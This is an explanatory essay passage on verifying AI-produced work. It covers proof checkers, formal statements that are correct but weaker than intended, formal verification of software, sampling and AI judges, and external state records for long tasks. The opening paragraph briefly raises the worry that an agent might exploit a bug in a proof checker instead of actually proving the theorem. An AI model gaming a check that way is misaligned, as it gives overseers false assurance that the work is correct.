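The volunteers used several checkers because a checker can have bugs too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that researchers found very few serious bugs in Lean's kernel over many years, until a short spike in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that an agent might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless explicitly asked to.

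Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. They also responded by building checkers that are themselves formally verified. Two of the verified checkers accepted the Riemann proof. Each comes with a proof that, assuming standard set theory, it can't accept a false theorem.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

No checker can determine whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a two-line Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right and compiles. In this version, *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* never equals *c*^*n* for natural numbers when *n* is at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, so the statement fails when *a*, *b* and *c* are all zero.

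Someone would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A statement that is true but weaker than intended is harder to catch, because its proof passes. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, some with Lean code. According to Xena, for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announced a proof of a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code was only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who saw only that the code had passed could easily have assumed it did.

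Exact checking still matters for leading models. Three of the papers without Lean code in the same release have since been retracted because of a sign error, a typical execution error.

People can usually check a statement much faster than a proof, but some statements are long. Xena describes an AI-written proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. The definitions needed to state the theorem take up about 5,600 lines, and the blog's author had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate ones. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case, because experts had checked its statement before anyone had a proof.

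### What the software proofs guarantee

Unlike a famous theorem, a piece of software has no agreed statement to prove, so someone has to decide what to prove about it. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

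The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to try to make it crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that Claude's proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes, rather than only the inputs a fuzz test tries. The proofs show that 239 test programs would finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code). The kernel of Rocq, another proof checker, accepted the proofs.

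Each guarantee applies to a model of a single-threaded program running under Linux on one kind of processor, and covers only the parts of the library that the test reaches. A compression library could also pass while returning the wrong data, as long as it didn't crash or break an assertion. Ruling that out takes a fuller specification, such as the published standard for the zlib compression algorithm. In Anthropic's project, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib follows that standard, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. The report gives the project's totals as about 180 million lines of proofs and hundreds of bugs.

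Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part is choosing what to prove and how to model the program. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but the mathematical examples also support it. In one case they discuss, an Anthropic engineer had Claude Opus 5.5 translate a program into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes. The fixes were real, but they did not show that the program was correct. A proof about a translated program applies to the original only if the translation is accurate.

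### Checking work that has no formal test

The Lean and Rocq results provide little evidence about tasks where no program can check the answer. People can review such work and catch misunderstood requests that a program would miss, but they are slow. At five seconds a line, one person working full time would need about 12 years to read the Riemann proof. People also get tired and skim, so they are poorly suited to finding one wrong digit among thousands.

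Checking a sample is faster than checking every step, but a small sample can't confirm a very low error rate. If a reviewer examines 300 random steps and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Ruling out a rate above one in 100 million would take about 300 million checked steps without an error.

Another model can review all of the work, but the models that judged runs on ShellBench and CatchBench were far from reliable, and a judge that misses many errors adds little protection. If a model makes one error in 10,000 steps and the judge misses half of its errors, one error in 20,000 steps remains, or about 50 in a million-step task.

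*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026) suggests that work is easier to check along the way when each step can be tested using only what comes before it. A checker can often test a line of code this way, for example by confirming that the types match. In a poem, whether a word works can depend on lines the model has not yet written. Much business work has parts of both kinds. For example, a program can confirm that a report's totals match the accounts, but it cannot judge whether the report gives good advice.

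### Keeping the record outside the model

Software can also protect a procedure by keeping the record of its current state. In *SKILL.state*, Badhe, Tiwari and Chung (2026) describe a system they built to do this. At each step, the model sees fixed instructions, a structured record of the current state and the latest event. It reasons in writing, then proposes an action and a change to the record. Software checks the proposed change and either applies it or makes the model try again. The software then deletes the reasoning, so the prompt stays about the same length throughout.

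In one test, Gemini 3 Flash managed a simulated warehouse with 500 shelves, storing, moving and shipping items as orders came in. The table shows the share of correct actions, averaged over five runs.

| Steps | Full history | Summary and recent steps | Full history and record | SKILL.state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 88% | 93% | 94% | 96% |
| 100 | 84% | 87% | 91% | 94% |
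| 200 | 74% | 84% | 88% | 94% |

The model was the same in every column, so the differences come from its input and how software handled the record. A shorter prompt alone doesn't explain the gain. When Badhe and colleagues cut the history to about the same length as SKILL.state's prompt, accuracy at 100 steps fell to 18%, because the model could no longer track where it had put things. With a summary of similar length, accuracy was 52%.

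SKILL.state also helped when something changed without the model's involvement, such as another worker moving an item. When the model could see the history, it kept acting on the old information for five to eight steps after an alert, but with SKILL.state it adjusted immediately. Every version failed in a fourth scenario, which involved a cancelled order.

The system did not always score highest. On a simulated software project, it scored 88% at 25 steps, compared with 94% for the model that saw both the history and the record, although it was ahead at 50 and 100 steps. Even 94% is far from reliable execution. If every action had an independent 6% chance of being wrong, a 200-action run would be error-free about once in 240,000 attempts.

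The validation mainly checks the record's format. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller model, scored only 42% at 100 steps in the warehouse. In 68% of its failures, it had overwritten or deleted entries that it should have kept. A format check won't catch such a change if the result is well formed. A stricter check could compare each change with the action taken and, for example, reject a change that empties two shelves when only one item was shipped.

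Badhe and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only if the record holds everything that later steps will need. If the model doesn't identify a detail as important when it first appears, the detail is lost. This may be why deleting old reasoning helped here but made gpt-oss-120b worse at calculating hashes.

### Is there a ceiling that no model can pass?

Majumdar argues that every task has a maximum reliability that no model can exceed, whatever its size. If that ceiling were below 100% for executing algorithms, external checks would always be necessary. The paper defines it as

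*R*\* = *I*(*X*; *Y*) / *H*(*Y*),

where *X* is the prompt and *Y* is the correct output. *H*(*Y*) measures how uncertain the output is before anyone sees the prompt, and *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the amount of that uncertainty the prompt removes. If there are 16 equally likely outputs, the uncertainty is 4 bits. A prompt that narrows them to 4 removes 2 bits, so *R*\* is 0.5.

In the running sum, the dictionary and the list of words determine the total, so the prompt leaves no uncertainty and *R*\* is 1. Majumdar puts arithmetic, formal proofs and fully specified code in the same category, so the ceiling doesn't rule out carrying out a supplied algorithm perfectly. But a ceiling of 1 doesn't guarantee success, since the wording of a theorem can determine whether a proof is valid long before anyone can find one.

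Two further results in the paper look more threatening. One gives a minimum failure rate, based on how much information the output requires and how much the prompt supplies. When *R*\* is 1, the formula gives a negative number, which rules out nothing. The other states that the chance of an acceptable output of *L* tokens is at most

γ(*L*) × *e*^(−ε*L*),

where ε is the smallest chance of a fatal error at any token, and γ(*L*) is a factor of at most 1 that accounts for errors caused by earlier ones. This is close to LeCun's argument and has the same gap. Majumdar assumes that ε is above zero because the task is ambiguous, but a running sum isn't ambiguous. Nothing in the proof prevents ε from being one in 100 million, which would allow a million-token output to succeed 99% of the time.

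Benchmark scores fit this reading. Majumdar looked at benchmarks on which the leading models' scores had bunched together. The top scores were all nearly perfect in mathematics, where programs can check the answers exactly, while scores on most writing benchmarks had levelled off well below the maximum.

The ceiling does matter when the instructions are incomplete. If a user asks for a report on "last quarter" without saying whether that means the calendar or the financial year, the prompt allows two reports. A larger model may guess better, but it can be sure only if it asks or finds the answer in another document. In Majumdar's framework, more context can close such gaps. Better execution won't close them, and a check built from the same incomplete instructions won't detect them.

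### Is greater capability enough?

The case for relying on better models is strongest for tasks of ordinary length. Completing 100 steps 99% of the time requires about one error per 10,000 steps, which GPT-5 roughly achieved on the running sum in 2025. Many jobs have fewer than 100 steps that matter, and agents can repair some of their mistakes. Checks also cost money to build and maintain. If models keep improving quickly, a company could spend months building a check for errors that the next model rarely makes.

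Average error rates can hide steps that a model nearly always gets wrong. A company that tested GPT-5.2 only on Checkers Jumping puzzles with 14 checkers of each colour would have had no warning of the hard steps with 15. An external check could at least have stopped the run at the first wrong board.

Others argue that reliability needs its own engineering. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability had improved much more slowly than accuracy, at least in models released up to May 2026. The best evidence for this view comes from experiments that keep the model fixed. Gemini 3 Flash went from 74% to 94% in the warehouse, and gpt-4.1-mini made a million correct moves inside MAKER. In both cases, however, the researchers could describe the whole state compactly. Someone has to design a new record of the state for each kind of work, and nobody has shown that this is practical when the relevant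 facts emerge only during the work.

The argument for using ordinary software is simpler. If a procedure is exact, there is no need for a model to carry out each step. Even a model that never made a mistake would be far slower and more expensive than a short program, as LEAD's token use on Checkers Jumping shows. Better models strengthen this argument because they write better programs.

Most real procedures mix exact steps with ones that need judgement, so no single approach suits every step. Suppose a company processes 1,000 expense claims. A model reads each receipt, and a program adds up the amounts and applies the spending rules. If the model misreads one receipt in 10,000, there is about a 10% chance that at least one claim is wrong, even if the program never makes a mistake. A model that reads receipts more accurately can lower that chance, and so can checking the amounts against the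 company's card statements.
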